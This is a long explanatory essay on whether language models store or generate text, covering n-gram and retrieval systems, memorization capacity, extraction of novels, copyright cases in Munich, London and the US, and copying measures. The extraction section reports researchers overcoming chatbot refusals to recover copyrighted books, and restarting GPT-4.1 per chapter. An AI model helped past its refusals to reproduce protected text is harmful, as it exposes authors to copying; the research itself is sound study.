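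In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) proposed taking as a null hypothesis the idea that language models are real-life versions of Block's machine. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), they concluded that the models are not literally such machines. Models memorize some passages word for word, but they also produce text that is absent from their training corpus, and their capacity to memorize is limited. Millière and Buckner take more seriously the sceptical view that models fill in the gaps between memorized examples. The argument that there are too many possible texts to store doesn't refute this view, because it applies only to whole texts. With ten choices per word, there are only 100,000 possible five-word phrases, and a corpus might easily contain them all. However, a machine that stored these phrases would still have to choose which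 ones to put together.

### The Library of Babel

Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" (1941) shows why having the text is not enough. His library contains every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and about 80 characters to a line, in an alphabet of 25 symbols. That makes 1,312,000 characters per book and 25^1,312,000 books. For any letter you might receive, some book contains the best possible reply. Others contain that reply with a single misprint, or a reply that gives the opposite advice, and nearly all the rest are gibberish.

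A librarian needs a book's address to fetch it. If the addresses use the same 25 symbols as the books, there are too few short addresses for all the books, so nearly every book needs an address about as long as its own text. The simplest catalogue would use each book's full text as its address, but then a person would have to write the perfect reply in order to request it. Searching the shelves for a catalogue doesn't help either, because the library contains a vast number of false catalogues as well as a true one.

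Removing the gibberish shortens the addresses, but someone still has to choose a sentence. In the example with ten choices per word, each of the 10^20 sensible sentences could have a twenty-digit address, with each digit giving the position of the next word in a list of ten candidates. Working out the right address means making the same choices a writer makes. Someone also has to decide which ten words are sensible at each point, and in Block's machine the programmers did that in advance.

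A chatbot may answer a ten-word request with a whole page, but ten words are too few to single out one page among all possible pages. The program's random draws supply some of the missing choices, but random draws in Borges's library would bring up gibberish. The model must therefore narrow the options to words that make sense and suit the request. A critic can still suppose that it does this by consulting stored text at every step, and people have built machines that work this way.

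### Writing from a store, one word at a time

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how he generated text by hand from a book. He opened the book at random and wrote down a word from the page. He then opened the book somewhere else, read until he found the same word, and wrote down the word after it. He repeated this with each new word. The result included the phrase "frontal attack on an English writer that the character of this", most of which Shannon thought was not at all unreasonable as English. The result was clearly better than a sample in which he had chosen words only by how common they are, which began "representing and speedily is an good apt or come", but neither sample is about anything.

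Shannon's method looks at only the previous word. Looking at more words should help, but he found the labor became enormous. Later researchers had computers count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A 5-gram model, for example, looks up the last four tokens and checks what followed them in the corpus. Larger values of n were impractical for a long time because the tables grew too big.

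*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on phrase length. Its system sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the system can count them quickly by finding the first and last. The full index covers 5 trillion tokens. To predict the next token, the system finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then checks which token followed each occurrence.

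Liu and colleagues tested this on human writing, using a corpus of 360 billion tokens after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test material. They counted a prediction as correct if the system gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The system predicted 47 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. When the matching passage was at least fifteen tokens long, it was correct more than 75 per cent of the time. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names such as "Trinity College", but not very good at predicting which name would come up.

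A store that can predict nearly half of what people write next might seem to be well on the way to writing. But in this test the human author supplies the text at every step. If the system guesses wrongly, it gets the correct token anyway and starts again from there. A system that writes by itself has to continue from its own choices, and the longest-match rule then has a drastic consequence:

1. Suppose that the longest ending of the text so far that occurs in the corpus is a passage P.
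2. The system adds a token that came after P somewhere in the corpus. The passage P plus this token therefore also occurs in the corpus.
3. This is now the longest match. Any longer one would have to contain a match longer than P, and there wasn't one.
4. The next token must extend that passage in turn, and so must every token after it.

Everything the system adds is thus one continuous quotation, which ends only when the document does. If several documents share the opening words, the system has some choice about which to follow, but it can never combine them. The toy model from Downes produced "Mary had a nice lamb" because it used only the word "a" to choose the next word. The longest-match rule would use all of "Mary had a" and continue with "little lamb" every time. A store with a short memory can produce something new, but the text soon becomes incoherent, as Shannon's sample does.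 Unlimited memory keeps the text coherent because the system is then copying what somebody else wrote.

Liu and colleagues also combined their store with language models by averaging the two sets of probabilities. They measured the result by perplexity, which is the constant e raised to the average penalty per token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The store reduced the perplexity of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 4.65 to 3.95. But in preliminary experiments with open-ended writing, the store did not seem to help and could do harm. It sometimes proposed completely irrelevant tokens, which sent the text off the subject. We should expect this from the matching rule, because when a model has just written something new, the longest match may be only a few words, and whatever followed those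 words elsewhere may have nothing to do with the subject.

### A model with a store attached

A better system would look for passages that resemble the current one even if the words differ. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built one called kNN-LM, short for "k-nearest neighbor language model". They ran a trained language model over a large collection of text. At each position, they saved the list of 1,024 numbers with which the model represented the text so far, together with the token that came next. To make a prediction, the system computes the same kind of list for the new text and finds the 1,024 saved lists closest to it. Each of these neighbors votes for the token that followed it, and closer neighbors count for more. The system then mixes the votes with the model's own prediction:

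final probability = λ × (probability from the store) + (1 − λ) × (probability from the model)

One test passage described a New Zealand rugby team's tour and broke off after "Having made a significant impact on the". The correct next word was "development", and the model gave it a probability of 0.124. The store contained a sentence about the team's captain with the phrase "lasting impact on the development", and it gave the word a probability of 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the best value in the main experiment, the combined probability is 0.34.

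Adding the store reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the store contained only text that the model had already trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues also compared a model trained on 100 million tokens, which had a perplexity of 19.59, with one trained on about 3 billion, which had a perplexity of 15.17. When they let the first model search the 3 billion tokens without further training, its perplexity fell to 13.73, so it predicted text better than the model trained on all of them.

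The search depends on something the model learned, so this result gives less support than it seems to for the idea that writing is mostly retrieval. The model has to treat "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" as similar, although they share only one word. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the store with a simple n-gram model, perplexity improved by only about 0.2. Memorizing the training text also helped much less than searching it. They trained a model until it could predict every token in that text perfectly, but it did much worse than the ordinary model on new text, with a perplexity of 28.59 against 17.96. Mixing its predictions with the ordinary model's improved perplexity by just 0.1, compared with 1.9 from the searchable store.

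The store also helps less as the model gets better. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work? (2023)* tested versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with stores of Wikipedia text. The store lowered perplexity by 3.41 points for a version with 82 million parameters, but by only 0.80 for one with 774 million.

A store of text can improve a language model's predictions without improving its writing. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation (2023)* tested a small version of GPT-2 with and without a store by having it continue the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. The store improved the model's predictions, reducing perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. But when three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations, they preferred the ones written without the store 51 per cent of the time. Both versions made serious mistakes. The plain model described a man who was born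 in 1584 and still alive in 1742, and the version with the store described a northbound road that curved both northeast and northwest.

The study offers two explanations for why the store clearly improved prediction but brought no visible improvement in the writing. First, the store improved the prediction of only 42 per cent of tokens. It helped with some of those enough to improve the average, but it made predictions of the other 58 per cent slightly worse, and getting one rare name exactly right doesn't make up for a string of poor choices. Second, the store's predictions lost certainty faster than the model's as the text went on, probably because the generated text looked less and less like anything in the store. The comparison could also have missed a modest benefit, because the raters often disagreed and all the writing was poor.

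*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) repeated the experiment with stronger models, of seven or eight billion parameters, and tested them on questions instead of open-ended writing. A store often helped a little with simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was favorable, but mostly made the results slightly worse on tasks that required reasoning. One model solved 14.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems without a store, and 13.5 per cent with one built from nearly 4,000 mathematics textbooks. A single difference this small is weak evidence, but most of the differences on reasoning tasks were in the same direction.

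These models are far weaker than current ones, and today's chatbots don't search the way kNN-LM does. A chatbot can work on whole passages together, whereas kNN-LM uses stored passages only to help predict the next token. This limited kNN-LM on a question about an actor who starred in the television series *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The two facts were in separate paragraphs of Wikipedia. kNN-LM kept finding actors from *Stargate SG-1* but could not check whether they had also appeared in *Twin Peaks*.

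Geng and colleagues then made sure that the retrieved neighbors always included the right answer. This raised the score on one multiple-choice test from 56 to 96 per cent. On two sets of open-ended questions, the scores roughly doubled but stayed below 50 per cent, so the system still often failed to choose the right answer from the neighbors.

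## How much of its training text does a model store?

kNN-LM keeps its store outside the model, where anyone can count what is in it. A plain language model has no such file. Whatever it keeps of its training text has to fit into its parameters, along with everything else it has learned, so the capacity of the parameters sets a ceiling on the store. The ceiling turns out to be low, but models use the room very unevenly.

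### How many bits fit in a parameter

Suppose a model's training text includes the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. If the model answers correctly, it may have stored the digits, or it may be able to multiply. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure how much a model has stored and how much it can work out.

They measure in bits. The more probable a model finds a passage, the fewer bits it takes to write the passage down with the model's help. A passage with a probability of one in eight takes three bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language:

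unintended memorization = (bits needed with the reference model alone) − (bits needed with both models)

Encoding a passage with both models means using whichever model gives it the higher probability. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 20 with the tested model (invented figures), the tested model has memorized 80 bits of it. If both models can multiply, both can encode the digits of 2^100 in very few bits, so the difference is close to zero. Morris and colleagues use "generalization" to mean what a model has learned about the source of its data in general, as opposed to particular passages.

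Researchers measured how much a model can hold by training models on random noise, which leaves nothing to generalize. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to store, so a sequence takes 704, and no rule of grammar or arithmetic can reduce that. The researchers trained models of GPT-2's design, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The models memorized the small sets completely. With larger sets, the amount they stored stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much noise they saw. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 of the sequences.

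Each parameter took up 16 bits of memory. Doubling this to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra memory stored nothing. These estimates are minimums, because training doesn't always find the best use of the parameters.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with duplicates removed. Memorization rose with the amount of text until the models were full. After that it fell, and the models got better at predicting text they had not seen. In one test, the models received the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and had to complete it. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage correctly, but as the sets grew, the success rate fell until it nearly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. They could still complete some passages word for word, but having trained on a passage hardly helped.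 One possible explanation the researchers mention is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, which makes it generalize.

This would support the defenders' view, since it implies that models learn because they run out of room to store text. A shortage of room may push a model to generalize, but some models apparently generalize without one. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the same method to small models learning division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as the hours do on a clock, and measured a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per parameter. Some of their models had room for far more than the whole training set and still learned the rule straight away. Larger models memorized the answers first and found the rule later. Song and Ye describe a race between memorizing and generalizing,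 in which larger models memorize faster. However, modular arithmetic is very different from prose.

### The sum for a large model

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of that size can hold 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes. A token averages about four characters, so the corpus takes up about 60 terabytes, roughly 1,900 times as much. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at only about 7 terabytes, but that is less than half a byte per token, which seems possible only if the text is heavily compressed. Even at that size, the model could hold less than half of one per cent of the compressed file.

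File sizes exaggerate the gap, because ordinary text is partly predictable and so contains less information than its characters could encode. The perplexity of 4.65 that Liu and colleagues reported for Llama 2 corresponds to about 2.2 bits per token. At that rate, 252 billion bits would hold about 114 billion tokens, or about 0.75% of the corpus. Even this estimate is too high, because a model that used all its parameters to store passages would have none left for general knowledge of the language, and without that knowledge it would need far more than 2.2 bits per token.

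This estimate is an extrapolation from small models. The largest model in the experiments with noise had 20 million parameters, and the model considered here is 3,500 times bigger. Lemley and Cooper warn that the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from very specific training conditions and that people easily mistake it for a general fact about language models. Using Song and Ye's figure instead reduces the estimated capacity to about 7 gigabytes.

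Whatever the exact figure, a model of this size could not store all the text it learned from. Storing the whole corpus at 2.2 bits per token would take about 470 bits per parameter, and a parameter typically has only 16. A critic could still argue that the model stores a selection of the text, or many short fragments.

### Books that models keep almost whole

A small share of a huge corpus is still a lot of text. The first Harry Potter novel has about 80,000 words, or perhaps 105,000 tokens. At 2.2 bits per token it would take up about 29 kilobytes, so 31 gigabytes could hold roughly a million books that long. A model could therefore store a few famous novels in full with hardly any effect on the average.

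Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for such books in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They tested 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers had used for training. Their procedure for each book was as follows:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens and give the model the first 50.
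2. Multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to each of the next 50 tokens. The product is its chance of reproducing all 50 exactly.
3. Count the passage as extracted if that chance is at least one in a thousand.
4. Move ten characters further into the book and repeat. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 passages in this way.

A threshold of one in a thousand is demanding, because to reach it a model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 per cent. The researchers tested this threshold on four books published after the Llama models' training had ended. They report that no passage came close to it, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these novels, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion.

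Most models stored very little of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows the share of two novels that three models would each reproduce with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B may have memorized only about 0.6 per cent of the passages in Books3 on average, but it memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. It also memorized about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 and 6 per cent for similarly sized models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Longer prompts sometimes extracted more text. Prompts of 50 tokens extracted an eighth of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and prompts of 800 tokens extracted nearly four-fifths.

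These tests recover a book in fragments, each prompted with text from the book itself. Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output. They added only the chapter headings. The model produced nearly the whole 304-page Harry Potter novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Their reference copy had British spelling while the output had American spelling, which suggests that the model had also learned from other copies.

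The 200 books tested are about 0.1 per cent of Books3, and the researchers picked half of them by hand, partly because they expected popular books to show more memorization. The results therefore can't show what share of all books a model stores. They probably understate how much of these books the models stored, because the method can miss passages that are in the parameters.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their owners keep the parameters private and train the models not to recite books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 on fourteen books: eleven in copyright, two in the public domain, and a novel from July 2025 that none of the models should have seen. They supplied a short passage from the beginning of each book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more.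 They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order.

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Longest matching passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok complied with the request, but the researchers had to overcome refusals from the other two models. Claude also reproduced more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less. The researchers recovered nothing from the new novel, as expected, and nothing from *The Duchess War*, one of the older novels.

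The researchers caution against ranking the models by these figures because they used different settings for each model and mostly report a single run per book. GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter, and it produced more of the text when they restarted it at each chapter. They also chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Reproducing a novel from Claude often cost over $100, so nobody would do it to avoid buying a paperback. The figures don't measure how often chatbots copy text when nobody is trying to make them.

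Models often kept writing after they could no longer reproduce the text. GPT-4.1 produced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* that counted as a copy, but it wrote a version of the opening scene in its own wording, with the right characters meeting the right monsters in the snow. A store that returns only whole passages couldn't have done this.

### Repeated passages and predictable ones

Repetition explains much of the unevenness. Each time a passage appears in training, the parameters are adjusted slightly to make it more likely. After a single appearance, adjustments from other text can largely cancel the effect, but a passage that appears on thousands of web pages produces thousands of adjustments in the same direction. Storing a passage also takes the same number of bits however often it appears, but lowers the training penalty each time. When a model has limited capacity, storing repeated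 text therefore reduces the total penalty most for the space it uses.

Evidence from books also suggests that models are more likely to memorize widely copied text. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that people often quote online. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete some passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those passages were Coates's quotations from widely copied sources, such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

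Newer Llama models generally store more of a given book than older ones of similar size, so repetition can't fully explain how much a model stores. Sag adds in *The Fallacy of Compression* that when a text appears in training can also matter, but that beyond such generalities nobody can predict which works a model will store.

A model may also complete a passage correctly because almost anyone could. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", followed by "John Doe". Even if that exact sentence is in the corpus, the model may suggest the name only because "John Doe" is a common placeholder. They divide a passage into an opening, the prefix, and a continuation, the suffix, and compute:

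ratio = P(suffix given prefix) / P(suffix)

The ratio is the probability of the continuation after its real opening, divided by its average probability after openings taken at random from the corpus (5,000 of them in the main tests). Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.02 after the murder sentence and 0.005 on average. The ratio is 4, so the opening made little difference. If a rare name also had a probability of 0.02 after that sentence but averaged 0.00001, the ratio would be 2,000, and the model would be linking the name to that opening. Tiwari and colleagues count a passage as memorized only if the ratio is high and the model is also reasonably likely to produce the continuation. In their data, "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358, while a phrase ending in the name of Leon Jaworski, the Watergate prosecutor, had a ratio of 3.

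The test was applied to passages that the usual method counts as memorized in Meta's early Llama and OPT models. In the largest versions, between 55 and 90 per cent of these passages failed. Failure rates were highest for names of four tokens. Around 40 per cent failed even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the corpus.

To check the ratio, the researchers retrained a small model without each of 50 passages in turn and measured how much worse it did on the missing passage. Retraining tests more directly whether a model's answer depends on one passage, but it takes far too much computation for large models. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the ratio depends on where the researchers set the threshold, and they have tested it only on base models.

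The ratio also doesn't distinguish an answer the model stored from one it worked out. It only separates text that is specific to an opening from text that is common everywhere. In the example from Morris and colleagues, the digits of 2^100 are very improbable after a random opening but very probable after "What is 2^100?", at least for a model that can multiply. The ratio would be enormous even if the model had never seen the answer. Retraining without the passage would show that the model had worked it out, because it would still get the answer right.

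This does little to weaken the findings about novels. A fifty-token passage from a story is not a stock phrase or the answer to a sum, and even a good model is bad at guessing such passages, as the results for the 2025 books show.

### Is a model a compressed copy?

Some critics accept that a model is far smaller than its corpus and reply that it is a compressed copy. The claim has a respectable mathematical basis, because predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A method called arithmetic coding turns any language model into a compressor. Take the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", for which the model in the earlier example gave "right" a probability of 0.665, "around" 0.245 and "back" 0.090:

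1. The sender and the receiver both have the model. Each divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments as long as the probabilities, so "right" gets 0 to 0.665, "around" gets 0.665 to 0.910, and "back" gets the rest.
2. If the next token is "around", the sender keeps that segment and divides it in the same way for the token after it, using the model's new probabilities.
3. At the end of the text, the length of the remaining segment equals the probability that the model gave to the whole text. The sender transmits a binary number that falls inside the segment. A short segment takes more digits to pick out, about −log₂ of its length.
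4. The receiver uses the model to draw the same segments and reads off the tokens one by one.

With this method, "right" takes about 0.6 bits and "back" about 3.5. The penalty that training reduces is this number of bits expressed in different units, so making a model better at prediction also makes it better at compression. A compressor also works as a predictor, since using n bits to encode a text in effect gives that text a probability of 2^−n.

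The receiver, however, needs the transmitted number as well as the model, because the model alone doesn't determine which text the sender chose. The method works just as well for new text that the model never trained on. As Lemley and Cooper point out, the mathematics shows that a model can efficiently encode the kind of text it trained on, but not that each training text can be recovered from the model. At 2.2 bits per token, a typical passage of fifty tokens needs a number of about 110 bits. A memorized passage of the same length, with a probability of 0.99 for every token, needs less than one bit, so the model supplies practically the whole text by itself only when the passage is memorized.

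The writer Ted Chiang made the compression argument famous in 2023, when he called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG" of the text on the web. A JPEG saves space by discarding detail, so it reproduces an approximation of the picture. Cooper and Grimmelmann added that some parts of this JPEG are perfectly sharp. Alex Reisner went further in "AI's Memorization Crisis", a 2026 article in *The Atlantic* that drew on the extraction studies by Cooper, Ahmed and their colleagues, and concluded that language models copy rather than learn.

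Sag, a legal scholar, replies that "compression" is technically accurate but thoroughly misleading. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of sound from every song, by rules its designers chose, and listeners accept the result as the song. A language model keeps one novel and loses another, and nobody planned which. So calling training compression doesn't tell us how much detail survives, and the survival of one book is no evidence about another. Sag quotes a lawyer at a hearing in the American case Bartz v. Anthropic, who described an expert comparing training to making a ZIP file that loses some of its contents. The comparison is flawed because a ZIP file loses nothing.

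Sag is right that the label can't replace measurement. Reisner's contrast between learning and copying is also weak because good compression often requires learning. In Sloan's example of the squares, the rule is shorter than a long table and also covers numbers outside it. A model that compresses text it has never seen must have learned something about how people write. The compression argument therefore supports the critics only on passages that a model reproduces with almost no help, and it gives the defenders some support on everything else.

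The word "memorization" is also disputed, although the measurements do not depend on whether a model has a mind. Sumner's November 2026 essay *The Model Cannot Hold* examines the complaint that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. The newspaper put the word in quotation marks and supported it with a single paper in which the word's meaning for such models was still unsettled. Sumner objects that memorizing, for people, has traditionally involved having something in mind. Lemley and Cooper agree that the term is unfortunate but insist that it is technical shorthand, not a comparison with people.

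### What the courts made of it

The Munich court that ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025 did not require it to show where in the parameters the lyrics were, as Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that copyright law's exception for text and data mining applied. It held that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. OpenAI is appealing the ruling. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* reported in April 2026 that the company says the court misunderstood how the models work.

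The same court has since applied its reasoning to music. It ordered Suno, a company whose program generates songs, to pay damages, as Rath (2026) reported on 31 July in *Klage der Gema*. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* describes GEMA's test of six well-known songs. GEMA entered each song's lyrics, title and style, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. The court recognised original elements of the compositions in the results and again ruled out coincidence. It also repeated its comparison with JPEG and MP3 files, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes, contradicting the London ruling in Getty Images v Stability AI.

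The London judge had reasoned from how training sets the weights. In a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, the judge wrote that a single training image "has only a limited impact" on the parameters. That is true of a typical image or web page, but there can be exceptions, like Harry Potter. The two courts also had different evidence about different kinds of model, so their findings of fact may conflict less than their conclusions do.

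In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that the training itself was fair use, which American copyright law permits. He wrote that the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to a flood of competing works. Two days later, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same federal court, ruled for Meta in a similar case but rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can produce countless competing works with very little effort.

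The comparison with schoolchildren assumes that a model learns to write, which is the disputed point. These cases did little to test that assumption. Ahmed and colleagues note that, according to both judgments, the authors who sued had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The Munich court used this lack of evidence to distinguish the American cases from Suno's.

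Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if a user can easily extract it. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases.) They focus on how much the user has to supply. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types the whole play, whereas opening a stored file takes only its name. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B contains *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, because a few words are enough to extract them.

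The hard cases lie between these extremes. If a model reproduces a passage once in a thousand attempts, the other 999 outputs are not copies, and it seems odd to say that the model already contained them all. Lemley and Cooper find their own test unsatisfying as policy, partly because it could expose companies to enormous damages for releasing models that mostly produce new text.

Llama 3.1 70B was trained on the novel *Sandman Slim*, but Lemley and Cooper could not extract its text with prompts of any length they tried. Given the first few sentences, the model continued with a page of hard-boiled narration that isn't in the book. The narrator introduced himself as James Stark, known to his friends as Sandman Slim, two names that appear in the novel but were not in the prompt.

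## How much of what models write is copied?

Llama 3.1 70B recited a Harry Potter novel because researchers had given it the opening words. Most users never do this. They ask for a letter of complaint or a bedtime story, and a model that can recite a novel may still write these without copying a line. If the critics are right that models only give back stored text, the letter and the story must be copied too. To test that claim, researchers must measure how much models copy when nobody is trying to make them do it.

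### Copying without being asked

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) distinguish a model's ability to reproduce training text from its tendency to do so. They tested three base models whose developers have published the entire training corpus. The largest, OLMo 3, has 32 billion parameters and a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. The others were Comma and DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish. For each kind of prompt, each model wrote 10,000 passages of up to 256 tokens, and a program searched the corpus for matching runs of text.

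Short matches are little evidence of copying. The researchers checked that their prompts were not in the corpora, but the prompts still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the corpora on average. None shared a run longer than 49 tokens, so the table counts only runs of at least 50. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of model and corpus.

| What the model was given | Passages with a copied run of 50 tokens or more |
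|---|---|
| An everyday sentence that is not in the corpus | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from an unseen source that resembles the corpus | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

Barmina and colleagues turn such rates into a propensity score:

propensity = (rate without an attack) / (rate without an attack + rate with an attack)

The attack gives the model the opening of a training document. A score of 0.5 means that the model copies equally often with and without the attack, and a higher score means that it copies more often without it. On long runs, prompts made of ordinary sentences scored between 0.035 and 0.22. With no prompt, OLMo 3 scored 0.82, because it copied in 41.4 per cent of passages, compared with about 9 per cent under attack.

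The lack of a prompt helps explain that last result. The model has only a marker for the start of a document, so it produces the sort of text that documents in its corpus contain. Of 100 matching passages inspected for OLMo 3, 72 were computer code or coding exercises. About half of Comma's were code and software licences, and DFM Decoder produced formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers. People also copy licences word for word. But boilerplate doesn't explain all the matches, because 6.6 per cent of Comma's unprompted passages contained a long run of text that occurs only once in its corpus.

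These were base models, and the prompts were not real requests. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested the chatbots of the time on 15 ordinary writing tasks, such as travel posts, film reviews and tutorials. They could not see the training corpora, so they searched 10 terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters, or roughly nine words. Depending on the model, these matches covered between 7 and 15 per cent of the characters in the output.

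The task made a large difference. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27 per cent, while half of the stories written for prompts from a Reddit fiction forum contained no such run. Only about 2.5 per cent of texts had a run of at least 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 had one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus once reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

Some of the shorter matches are clichés, such as Llama 3.1 8B's "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which is exactly 50 characters long. Others, such as "they had to be very careful not to let the German", occur on only a few pages. Memory clearly contributes, because news articles about events before the end of a model's training overlapped with the web almost twice as much as articles about later events. Telling the models not to reproduce existing text reduced the overlap, from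 about 16 per cent to 6 per cent in the Llama models, but some matching runs of 600 characters or more remained.

### How to count copied phrases

Most studies of copying use n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in a reference corpus. Suppose a corpus consists of two sentences, "The landlord kept a spare key in the kitchen" and "She found a heron in the bath", and a model writes "The landlord kept a heron in the bath".

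| Words in a run | Runs in the new sentence | Runs missing from the corpus | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | none | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | "kept a heron" | 17% |
| 4 | 5 | "landlord kept a heron", "kept a heron in" | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | all but "a heron in the bath" | 75% |
| 6 | 3 | all | 100% |

How original a sentence seems depends on the length of the runs of words we count, since all its word pairs can appear in a corpus even if none of its six-word runs do. This happens in real corpora because, as runs get longer, the number of possible runs soon exceeds the number of places where one could start. Common phrases also take up many of those places, since a corpus may contain "at the end of the day" millions of times. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted only runs of four, five and six words because nearly all shorter runs appear in a large corpus and nearly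 all longer ones do not.

A novelty figure therefore means little without the length of the word sequences compared and a similar figure for human writing. The figure also doesn't show how a model produced a new combination, such as a heron in a bath. The model may have joined two stored phrases or chosen each word separately, and the score would be the same.

### Do people copy less?

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues introduced a set of tests called RAVEN and made an early comparison of model text with human text. Text from GPT-2 and similar models was less novel than human text in small details, such as which word depends on which, but at least as novel in overall sentence structure. The models occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words. William Merrill and colleagues built a faster index, Rusty-DAWG, and reported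 in 2024 that model text was less novel than human text for runs of more than four tokens and more novel for shorter ones. Larger models produced less novel text than smaller ones.

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) combined different lengths of copied text into a single Creativity Index. For each minimum length, they calculated the share of words that lie outside every copied run of at least that length. In the heron sentence, three of the eight words lie outside when the minimum is five, because "a heron in the bath" covers the rest, and all eight do when the minimum is six. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of minimum lengths. Professional authors and famous speakers scored 66 per cent higher than models on average, with the largest gap in speeches and the smallest in poems.

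Lu and colleagues removed any document that copied or quoted the human text, because a famous novel would score zero if the corpus contained a copy of it. Some such filter was necessary, but this one could also remove a source that the author had borrowed from.

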